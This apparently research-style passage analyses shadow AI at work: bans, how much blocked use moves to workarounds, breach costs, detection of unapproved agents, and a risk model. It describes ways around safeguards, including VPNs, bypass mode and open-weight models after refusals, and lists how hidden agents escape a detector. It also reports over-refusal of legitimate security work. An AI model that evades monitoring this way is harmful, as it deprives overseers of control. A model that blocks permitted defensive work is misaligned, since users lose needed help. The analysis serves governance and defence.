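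By contrast, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that participants in the Australian interviews had seen no unapproved agents, and one called what they had seen "very casual shadow AI". The interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026, so they overlapped with OpenClaw's sudden popularity. Infrastructure operators may have fewer unapproved agents than software companies do. But most participants were senior, and shadow IT research gives good reason to doubt that senior people would know about unapproved agents. Some participants also said that administrators could install anything, and that they had discovered AI systems built by staff only when the builders wanted to share them.

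Unapproved agents are probably still much rarer than unapproved chatbots among office staff in general. They are probably more common among developers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's sample of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had at least one Model Context Protocol connector installed. Many of these connectors may have had approval, but the vendor also found some missing from the central inventory.

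### What happened after companies banned AI tools

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Those employees chose what to upload. The bans on OpenClaw three years later responded to a broader danger, since an agent can find and send files that its user never selected.

The first of these bans came within weeks of the agent becoming popular. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) reports that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, three large South Korean technology companies, banned it in early February. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) adds Meta later that month. Both entries are machine-written summaries of news coverage. They give no figures on use before or after the bans, and nobody appears to have measured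 what staff at these companies did next.

The closest evidence comes from employers that revoked access to other AI tools. Vanta, which sells software for checking suppliers' security, analysed data from its customers' login systems between February 2024 and April 2026 and published the results in Cloud Security Alliance's *When Tokenmaxxing Leads to Riskmaxxing* (2026). At the average customer, employees reinstalled revoked tools more than 100 times in 30 days. They mostly went back to the same popular products, and those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor were among the most common.

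This shows that revoking a tool often fails to remove it, at least where the controls allow people to install it again. It is weaker evidence that bans lead people to hide their use, because Vanta could see these employees returning. Those who switched to a personal account or a home computer would probably not appear in the data. An average can also hide large differences between customers, and the count doesn't distinguish 100 people who each reinstalled a tool once from five people who did it 20 times. Vanta argues that employers should review new tools faster, and it sells software for doing so.

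Only one of the 27 Australian operators reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. The block may have worked because it came before people had formed a habit, which would fit what other participants said about inertia. Or staff may have moved to their own phones, where their employer could not see their AI use. Participants elsewhere worried about this, and one pointed out that people can always photograph their screens. One organisation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and studies that compare use before and after a ban are better evidence.

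Switching to a personal device is a less effective way around workplace restrictions for agents than for chatbots. An employee can photograph a document and ask a chatbot about it without touching any company system. An agent on a home computer is of little use for work until it can reach the employee's email, files or calendar. An employer can block that access on any computer by letting only approved programs connect to those accounts. The employee can still copy files over by hand, but the agent, like a chatbot, then has only those files to work with.

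## How much blocked use moves elsewhere

An employer deciding whether to ban an agent needs the diversion rate, the share of tasks that move to a workaround because of the ban. Surveys of shadow AI can't measure this rate, because they count everyone who uses an unapproved tool, whatever the reason.

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff withdraws an approved chatbot that 200 of them use. Before the withdrawal, 300 staff used unapproved AI tools, and a year later 400 do. A survey would find that 40% of staff use unapproved tools, but only 100 of those people are new users, and some of them would have started anyway because AI use is growing almost everywhere. If the number at a similar company that kept its chatbot rose from 300 to 360 over the same year, the withdrawal probably accounts for about 40 new users, or 20% of the people who lost the chatbot.

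Measuring how much blocked use moves elsewhere requires usage figures from before and after the restriction, and a comparison group that did not face it. No study cited here has both for AI agents at work. The closest evidence comes from restrictions on websites and on ChatGPT.

### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking every visitor from nearly all of these states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. Blocked users could switch to a site that ignored the law, stop watching, or get past the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

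Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured all three responses using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users. The records showed the time spent on each site even when the person used a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, before and after each shutdown.

In the second month after a shutdown, people still spent 59% as much time on complying sites as before, which Brown and colleagues attribute to VPNs. Another 21% of the earlier time had moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 21% had ended. The diversion rate was therefore about 79%.

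The 59% may be too high, because it could include people who stayed on a complying site by proving their age. Brown and colleagues consider this unimportant because Pornhub, which offered no such option in most of these states, accounted for "the vast majority" of time on complying sites. But in their data, Pornhub accounted for only 1.40 of the 2.39 minutes a week spent on those sites, or about three-fifths. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, which implies that time on the other complying sites fell by only about 22%. Some of those other sites may also have introduced checks only after the browsing data end in 2024, because the researchers classified sites partly by how they behaved in May 2026.

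Pornhub alone gives a cleaner estimate. About 46% of the time spent there stayed on the site despite the block. If half of the rest moved to other sites and half ended, as happened for complying sites overall, the diversion rate was about 73%, counting both the time that stayed and the time that moved.

| Time spent before the restriction | All complying sites | Pornhub alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the same sites | 59% | 46% |
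| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 21% | About 27% |
| Ended | 21% | About 27% |
| Diversion rate | 79% | About 73% |

Total time on the 25 most-used adult sites fell by only about 10%, partly because half of that time had been on non-complying sites from the start. Banning one AI agent has the same limitation if many staff already use others.

These percentages may not apply to workplaces. The panel contained only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and did not capture private browsing. Users also risked little by evading the block, whereas an employee can be dismissed for it. A diversion rate of three quarters is therefore probably near the high end of what an employer should expect.

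### What search data can and cannot show

An earlier study of the same laws, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), used Google searches in states without such laws to estimate how searches would have developed if the laws had not passed. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below that estimate. Searches for XVideos, which did not comply, were 48.1% above it, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% above.

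The 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos could have replaced nearly all of the searches Pornhub lost or only a small share of them, because it is measured from a different starting number than Pornhub's 51% fall. Suppose people had been making 1,000 searches a week for Pornhub, so that the fall removed 510. If XVideos had also started with 1,000, it would have gained 481, enough to replace 94% of the loss. If it had started with 200, it would have gained 96, or 19% of the loss. The data come from Google Trends, which scales each search term to its own peak, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

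Search data also don't measure how much people use a site or a VPN. Someone who knows a site's address may never search for it, and someone who searches for a VPN once may use it for months or decide not to install it. Google infers a person's location from their internet connection, so a VPN user in Texas may appear to be searching from another state. The data don't include ages either, although the laws were meant to protect minors.

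Searches still indicate the direction of change. Lang and colleagues found that searches closely tracked traffic to both sites, with correlations above 0.8. In the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang, Listyg and colleagues conclude that users shifted to providers without age checks and that overall consumption probably fell. Brown and colleagues' browsing records support both conclusions.

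### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using the public activity of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

The study's best-known result is that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a developer published a new software release on a given day. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%, and only among developers who listed an organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly in this group, and none of the four did among other developers. With one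 significant result in eight comparisons, the drop could be a coincidence.

The evidence that people tried to evade the ban is stronger. Searches for VPNs rose, as did use of Tor, a network that can get around blocks. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers probably lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT and then worked as before.

That would explain the recovery, but so would other responses. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, remained available throughout the ban. Some developers may have switched to it, and others may have managed without AI. The diversion rate would include developers who bypassed the ban or switched to Copilot, but not those who managed without AI, and all three groups would look the same in GitHub's records.

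*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller immediate loss of 8.7% in Italian developers' productivity. It also explains that VPN use would reduce the ban's measured effect, because some people counted as having lost ChatGPT still had it. A small fall in output could therefore mean that the tool mattered little or that the ban stopped few people from using it.

### ChatGPT in countries where it is unavailable

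OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) estimated how often scientists in those countries used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a program to distinguish the polished versions from the originals by their wording, such as the word "delve", which early ChatGPT used often.

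Bao and colleagues applied a ChatGPT detector to preprints, which are papers that scientists post before journal publication. By August 2023, it detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. Chinese companies had not yet opened their own chatbots to the general public. Bao and colleagues describe a market in ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers that helped people get around the restrictions.

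This is good evidence that many scientists evaded the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the restrictions increased use or had no effect. Scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with English, so use in China might have been even higher with legal access. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in the restricted countries over the whole period. Even among these countries, demand may differ for reasons unrelated to access.

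The comparison is cleanest for the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in that period between countries with and without access. But the program flagged only around 3% of biomedical abstracts, and it had flagged about 2% before ChatGPT existed. With so little real use to detect, the study could have missed even a large proportional reduction.

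The program also detected only help with writing. If scientists with legal access used ChatGPT more for other tasks, such as coding, the comparison would understate their use. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be better than most workers at finding workarounds.

### Why crime often does not move

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, because critics of locks, street lighting and cameras often argue that these measures just move crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, containing 574 observations of whether crime had moved. The review found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% it found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure targeted, which it calls diffusion of benefits. When displacement occurred, it tended to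 be smaller than the reduction in crime.

A later review of measures covering larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was not common. These results are strong evidence against assuming that people always find another way.

The 26% is the share of observations in which some crime appeared to move. It does not measure how much crime moved, so it is not a diversion rate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. It recommends using the results only as a general guide.

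Crime may also move less readily than office work. A thief who took an unlocked bicycle on impulse may not look for another, and would risk arrest again if he did. A developer who loses access to an agent still has the same deadline and can install a similar one in minutes. Workplace bans could also produce some diffusion of benefits, if a warning about one agent makes staff more careful with others, but none of the studies of AI restrictions described here measured this.

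### When an AI provider refuses

AI providers also restrict their customers by training models to refuse some requests or by adding filters that block them. These restrictions are a particular problem for people who defend computer systems, because analysing an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. A defender whose request is refused can do the work by hand, apply for special access or try a less restricted model, often an open-weight one that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

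The evidence that refusals send legitimate users to other models is thin. It consists mainly of one well-documented incident and accounts from people in the industry.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were investigating a break-in by an autonomous agent. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines.

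Few companies could switch so easily. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, yet the change still delayed its response. Most security teams would have gone back to working by hand. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to publicise the episode. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that Hugging Face's chief executive built the business around open models and has opposed restrictions on them. In its own account, however, the company said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

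InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes other security teams turning to local open models after refusals. But one of its examples, the security company Crowdfense, uses local systems to look for software flaws so that the details stay under its control. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so the company might do this even if commercial models never refused.

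Refusal rates are better documented. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and zero for analysing logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests.

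The students had some reason to switch, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused only 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues didn't record whether any of them did. All three models they tested date from 2024, so current refusal rates may be quite different. The share of use that moves elsewhere could also exceed the refusal rate, because a defender who expects to be refused at a critical moment may move all their security work to another model, including requests the first would have answered.

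Better open-weight models make switching more attractive. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards. They warn that this helps attackers but accept that it can help defenders too. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the finding about the model's abilities is consistent with a US government assessment they cite. GLM-5.2 had already risen in the usage rankings on developer platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). It was also cheaper than the leading American models, so we can't tell from its popularity how many users switched because of refusals.

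Providers have tried to keep defenders by giving vetted users fewer refusals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme within days of the disclosure, but applying can be burdensome for others. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how a safeguard stopped the work after Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed only a one-line fix. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, show identity documents and give up any data-retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval. InternetUA also reports complaints that vetted users can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

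Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse. If teams also recorded what analysts did after each refusal, they would know how many tasks analysts moved to another model and how many they finished by hand or abandoned.

### School bans without results yet

The two largest US school districts restricted generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. There is no evidence yet from either district on how much use moved to phones and home computers.

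New York's ban could make a useful natural experiment, because researchers could compare the oldest students it covers with the youngest high-school students, before and after the ban began. They would need to measure use at home as well as at school, because less AI use on school laptops could mean either that students had stopped using AI or that they had waited until the evening.

### What makes diversion more likely

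How much use moves elsewhere seems to depend most on whether a close substitute exists. Of the time that users shifted to non-complying adult sites, almost all went to the two largest, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure ones. People apparently wanted something familiar that did the same job. The employees who kept reinstalling revoked AI tools also mostly returned to popular products. A ban on one coding agent is therefore likely to move a lot of work to a well-known rival if that rival does nearly the same thing.

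Switching also has to be easy. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to stop using adult sites, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more. Hugging Face could change models during an emergency because it already had the machines and expertise. Diversion should usually be higher for chatbots than for agents, because agents need access to company systems to be of much use.

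Users with a strong need are probably also more likely to take blocked work elsewhere, though the evidence for this is less direct. Scientists writing in a second language had a lasting reason to get around the restrictions on ChatGPT, and Hugging Face's staff needed to investigate an intruder. Someone who used an agent only to tidy up meeting notes might stop using it for that if it were blocked.

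The claim that weak detection increases diversion rests mostly on reasoning. None of the natural experiments varied the chance of being caught, and users of adult sites had little to fear in any state. The earlier research on security rules found more compliance where people thought detection was likely, so close monitoring of company computers should reduce diversion on them. It could also push some of the remaining use onto personal devices, and the employer would wrongly conclude that this use had stopped.

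An employer can estimate its own diversion rate by introducing a restriction in some teams a month or two before others. If the restricted teams' use of the approved agent falls by 100 tasks a week, and their traffic to other AI services rises by the equivalent of 40 tasks compared with the other teams, the diversion rate is at least 40%. The remaining 60 tasks may have been dropped, done by hand or moved to a phone, and anonymous interviews would help the employer find out which.

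## What workarounds cost

Some of the harm from workarounds is immediate and falls on whoever ran the agent, like the deleted files in the 290 reports described earlier. Most of the other harm falls on the employer, its customers or its security staff, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### Data breaches

The main figures on breaches come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and IBM sponsored and analysed the study. One in five of these organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure whether they had one.

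The report contains two easily confused estimates of the extra cost associated with shadow AI. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI, compared with $4.07 million at those with little or none. This well-known gap of $670,000 compares types of organisation, so it can include breaches in which shadow AI played no part. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches.

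Both the share and the cost rose in the 2026 edition, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of all breaches at $4.99 million. That average includes breaches that involved shadow AI, so excluding them gives a larger gap, shown in the last row below.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
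|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Reported an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost, all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost, breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Implied average, other breaches | About $4.39 million | About $4.69 million |
| Implied gap | About $240,000 | About $700,000 |

Ponemon studies different organisations each year, so the rise from 20% to 43% doesn't show that incidents doubled at any particular company. Companies may also have become better at recognising shadow AI.

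These gaps are correlations. An organisation with a lot of shadow AI probably also has loose control over its accounts and data, which would make a breach expensive even if nobody there used AI. In the 2025 edition, breaches cost $740,000 more at organisations with highly complex security systems than at those with simpler ones, and a severe shortage of security skills was associated with breaches costing $1.57 million more. Many organisations probably fall into more than one of these groups, so the gaps overlap. A company that investigates a breach more thoroughly also spends more and is more likely to find an unapproved tool. IBM acknowledges that the analysis omits organisational characteristics and that the sampling was not scientific. It also sells security products that address the problems it describes.

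Because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, the study can't show whether shadow AI makes breaches more likely. That effect could easily matter more than the one IBM measured. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a breach each year. Even if shadow AI caused the entire $670,000 gap, it would add an expected $33,500 a year. If it also raised the chance of a breach from 5% to 6%, that would add another $47,400 a year, which is 1% of $4.74 million.

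Much of this shadow AI was probably not a workaround either. In 2025, 63% of the organisations had no finished AI governance policy, so many of their staff may have had no restrictions to get around. An employer therefore can't treat $670,000 as the cost of restricting an agent too tightly.

The breached organisation first bears the costs of investigation, notification, repairs and lost business. It may then pass some of these on to customers, as 45% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 report raised their prices after the breach. IBM's totals leave out what people lose when their leaked data is misused. Customers' personal information was involved in 65% of breaches with shadow AI, compared with 53% of all breaches.

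Many leaks are never recorded as breaches. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) summarises research by Verizon, which found that source code was the type of data people most often submitted to outside AI models. The employer bears this risk, which is very hard to estimate because uploaded code may sit unused on a provider's server or may contain a password that someone later exploits.

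### Finding unapproved agents

An unapproved agent also leaves the employer without records. If customer data disappears, the security team can't look up what the agent did or who told it to. Lawyers can't preserve evidence for a lawsuit if it sits in a system that, as ComplexDiscovery puts it, "nobody knows exists". In the Australian interviews, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that infrastructure operators could appear to comply with regulations while lacking the records to prove it.

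Employers can recover some of this visibility by searching their computers. Canale and Soulis used their Windows program, Agent Detector, to test how well this works. It checks which programs are connected to a language model and whether they also run commands. It also looks at settings, installed software and traces of past use, but doesn't read prompts or files.

Canale and Soulis tested their detector on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs, running each five times on one laptop. The agents connected to real AI services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to the computer. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to an ordinary service, such as a library of software packages. Canale and Soulis compared their detector with a search for known program names and with two rules based only on behaviour,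 which flagged programs that kept an encrypted connection open while running commands.

| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Developers' normal work looks much like an agent's, so a detector has to identify the service each connection goes to. The name search found nothing because the synthetic agents were home-made scripts.

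Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliably it finds agents. An agent counts as found in the table if the detector caught it in most of the five runs, and two of the 12 agents were caught in only three. Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. Each scan also ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the agent was easiest to identify.

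In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a virtual machine. It also had trouble with agents that kept a single connection open. When a provider shares network addresses with other services, the detector identifies it from a record of recently used names, which Windows soon deletes. Canale and Soulis ran 12 such agents for six minutes each, and the detector could not identify any of their connections after the first five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss them.

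Real agents also pause between requests, so Canale and Soulis ran an agent that connected only intermittently, then scanned for it at 40 random moments. The detector detected it in 15 scans, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%.

By scanning hourly, an employer could still find most heavy users of such an agent, but would miss many people who use one for a few minutes. If each scan has an independent 38% chance of success, eight scans during a working day have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.62⁸) of finding the agent at least once, while two scans have only a 62% chance. These odds apply to a provider with its own network addresses, in this case Anthropic. With a shared address, the detector would also have to catch the agent running a command, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. At 10% per scan, eight scans would have about a 57% chance of finding the agent.

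It is less clear how much AI employers currently miss. The earlier claim that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI comes from Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026). Snyk sells tools for finding the rest, and the third appears to be a ratio of software components. An earlier volume of the same research, *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), found 0.24 AI models and 0.68 AI components of all kinds per code repository, so models made up 35% of the components. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) likewise describes the newer result as a footprint about three times larger than model inventories indicate. A team that listed only its models would miss the other two thirds, but these ratios don't show how many teams do that. They are also poor evidence about unapproved agents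 on laptops, because a count of components in repositories can't include an agent that left nothing there.

### Clearing up what agents leave behind

An employer that finds an agent may still have to remove the scripts and connectors the agent created. Canale and Soulis use the growth model described earlier to argue for detection, because an organisation can't deliberately remove something it hasn't found.

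But better removal alone has a limited effect. In their illustration, removing 15% of items a month leaves ten per employee, ten times the level they calculate for ordinary shadow IT. The long-run number of items per employee is the number each employee adds a month, divided by the difference between the monthly removal rate and the rate at which items create others. Getting down to one would require removing 60% a month, since 0.5 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 1. Reducing the number of new items, for example by offering an approved agent or limiting which connectors people can install, would probably be easier.

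In the model, these rates stay the same however large the stock becomes. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a real organisation would run into limits, such as employees' attention, computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks. All items in the model are also equally easy to remove, although a security team would probably find the conspicuous ones first. The model also doesn't include an estimate of the harm each item could do. A script that renames holiday photos counts as much as a connector to the customer database, so ten items per employee could be a minor nuisance or a serious risk.

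### Unreported incidents and misleading results

Hidden use also makes safeguards look better than they are. In the hypothetical company from the first section, permission prompts stopped 30 of 100 harmful commands. The log listed 45 of the other 70 and omitted the 25 that ran in an unapproved agent. If the company judged the prompts from its log alone, it would think they had cut harmful commands from 100 to 45, nearly twice the true reduction. It might then add more prompts, which would lead users to do more work in unapproved agents and make the logged results look even better.

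Employees also have a reason to keep quiet about accidents. Someone whose unapproved agent leaks a password has to admit breaking the rules to report it, and many employees in PagerDuty's survey said they had faced formal consequences for such use. If they say nothing, the security team doesn't know to cancel the password, and colleagues may make the same mistake. The harm then falls on people who had no part in the decision to use the agent. None of the studies cited here measured how many incidents go unreported for this reason.

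Published figures on incidents have the same weakness, because a company can count only the shadow AI it discovers. In IBM's 2025 edition, 20% of organisations reported a shadow AI incident, and the share would be 31% if every organisation that was unsure had also had one. In the 2026 edition, only 29% reported regular audits for unapproved AI, according to ComplexDiscovery. Security teams identified 57% of the breaches involving shadow AI in 2025, compared with 50% of all breaches. They may be better at spotting these breaches, or the ones they missed may never have been counted as shadow AI breaches.

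Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of no major incidents from shadow AI at the 27 Australian operators. This is mildly reassuring, since a serious power or water failure would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence that no documents leaked and no calculations went wrong, because the managers they interviewed could see only part of what their staff did.

Vendors lose information too. Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and automated review using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A developer who leaves Claude Code because of its approval prompts adds no more data to such comparisons, so Anthropic learns most about the users who tolerate its safeguards.

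### Work lost to safeguards

The costs of workarounds have to be weighed against the cost of complying. By the earlier estimate, reading 200 prompts a day would take a developer roughly 100 hours a year. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is $6,000 per developer, or $600,000 for a company with 100 of them. The hypothetical breach costs above came to about $81,000 a year. Both totals depend heavily on assumed numbers, and a single breach could cost far more than a year of prompts. Still, the company pays for the developers' time whether or not there is a breach, and that expense doesn't appear in its accounts.

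Developers who approve prompts without reading them save most of the time the prompts would take. Automated review is meant to save the same time with less risk, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users of automated review "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review).

The time saved by not reading prompts is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If prompts take 26 minutes of an eight-hour day, removing all of them gives the developer about 6% more working time. Prompts would have to take 96 minutes to account for a 25% increase. Fewer interruptions could make up some of the difference. Anthropic attributes the increase to agents being able to work longer without waiting for an answer. For example, an agent that would have stopped at a prompt while the developer was at lunch can finish the task.

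Self-selection could also explain much of it. Anthropic doesn't describe a control group, and people who chose automated review may already have been more productive or had more work suited to agents. If Anthropic compared the same people before and after the change, model improvements over that time could have raised their output anyway. Some of the comparison group may also have been using bypass mode, so they already saw no prompts. The true effect is probably positive, but 25% is best treated as an upper estimate.

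Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. Developers can submit more of them by splitting their work into smaller changes. A colleague usually has to review each one, so some of the time that automated review saves one developer may become extra work for another.

Automated review can also block legitimate work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 26 ordinary actions would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken block, so mistakes alone could produce Gusto's figure. Each mistaken block may disrupt the work only a little, because the agent usually finds another way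 to continue.

Users lose more under a complete ban, but how much depends on what the agent would have contributed. Canale and Soulis cite two experiments with very different results. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker, Rush and others, AI assistance made experienced developers take 19% longer on mature software projects. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and others, it made developers 55.8% faster on a well-defined programming task. Today's agents are far more capable than the tools in either experiment, so users probably lose more from a ban now than these results imply. The difference between the two results still suggests that the loss varies a lot from task to task.

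### What employers gain from workarounds

Workarounds also get useful work done. In IBM's explainer *What is shadow AI?*, Krantz, Jonker and McGrath (2024) say that employees use unapproved tools to automate repetitive tasks, try out ideas without waiting for approval and solve problems quickly. They offer no measurements, but the benefits are plausible, and IBM has little commercial reason to exaggerate them. Some of the software that agents leave behind is also valuable. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which almost one in three respondents said their employer had decided against buying a commercial product because staff could make their own with coding agents.

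A workaround is worth only as much as it improves on the best approved alternative. If an unapproved agent saves an employee an hour and the approved one would have saved 45 minutes, the workaround gains 15 minutes. If the employer has approved nothing, it gains the full hour. Strict bans therefore make workarounds more valuable to the people who use them, and more time is lost when the employer succeeds in stopping those people.

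If employers can see workarounds, they can also learn from them where their approved tools fall short. Gusto adopted automated review because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. A company can check the settings of an agent it manages to see whether bypass mode is on. If the engineers had quietly moved to another agent, Gusto would have been much less likely to notice that its prompts were the problem.

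## Estimating whether a restriction lowers total risk

A restriction makes some tasks safer but leads users to move others to tools that may be more dangerous. Whether total risk falls depends mainly on how many tasks move and how much riskier they become.

### Expected loss before and after a restriction

Expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so a one in a thousand chance of losing $50,000 counts as $50. An employer can compare expected loss before and after a restriction without knowing the dollar figure. The baseline is the average expected loss per task across all the tasks people would give an approved agent with no restrictions, and it is set at 1.

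After the restriction, some tasks stay with the approved agent, and the restriction removes a share *e* of their loss. A share *d*, the diversion rate, moves to a workaround, where each task has an expected loss of *k*. People drop a further share *a*. If dropped tasks do no harm, the new expected loss is

*L* = (1 − *d* − *a*)(1 − *e*) + *dk*

The restriction lowers total risk if *L* is below 1.

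At the hypothetical company from the first section, a quarter of the work moved to an agent as dangerous as the approved one without safeguards, so *d* was 0.25 and *k* was 1. The users who stayed stopped 40% of harmful commands, so *L* was 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70, which matches the 70 out of 100 harmful commands that still ran. If the other agent had been three times as dangerous, *L* would have been 1.2, and the permission prompts would have increased total risk.

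### The break-even diversion rate

Each task that stays saves *e*, and each task that moves adds *k* − 1. If nobody drops any tasks, the two effects cancel when (1 − *d*)*e* = *d*(*k* − 1). Solving for *d* gives the break-even diversion rate, above which the restriction raises expected loss:

*d*\* = *e* / (*k* − 1 + *e*)

| Loss removed from tasks that stay (*e*) | Loss per diverted task (*k*) | Staying tasks needed to offset one diverted task | Break-even diversion rate |
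|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9% |

A more effective safeguard raises the break-even diversion rate, but even a perfect one (*e* = 1) breaks even at 1/*k*. If diverted tasks are ten times as dangerous, improving *e* from 0.9 to 1 raises the break-even rate only from 9% to 10%, so the employer would do better to focus on keeping people in the approved agent. If *k* is 1 or less, no amount of diversion makes the restriction increase total risk.

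Dropped tasks raise the break-even rate a little. When *e* is 0.5 and *k* is 3, dropping a fifth of tasks raises it from 20% to 24%. But *L* counts only harm, and an employer could reduce *L* to zero by stopping all work, so the value of lost work needs a separate calculation.

### Withholding access to production

Suppose a company withholds the password to its live ("production") database from the approved agent and gives it a test copy instead. Assume that this removes 90% of the loss from tasks that stay with that agent, that developers move 5% of tasks to another agent under their own login, and that the moved tasks become twice as dangerous. Then *L* is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195, about four fifths lower than without the restriction. The break-even diversion rate is 47%, so the restriction would still reduce loss if *d* were much higher than 5%.

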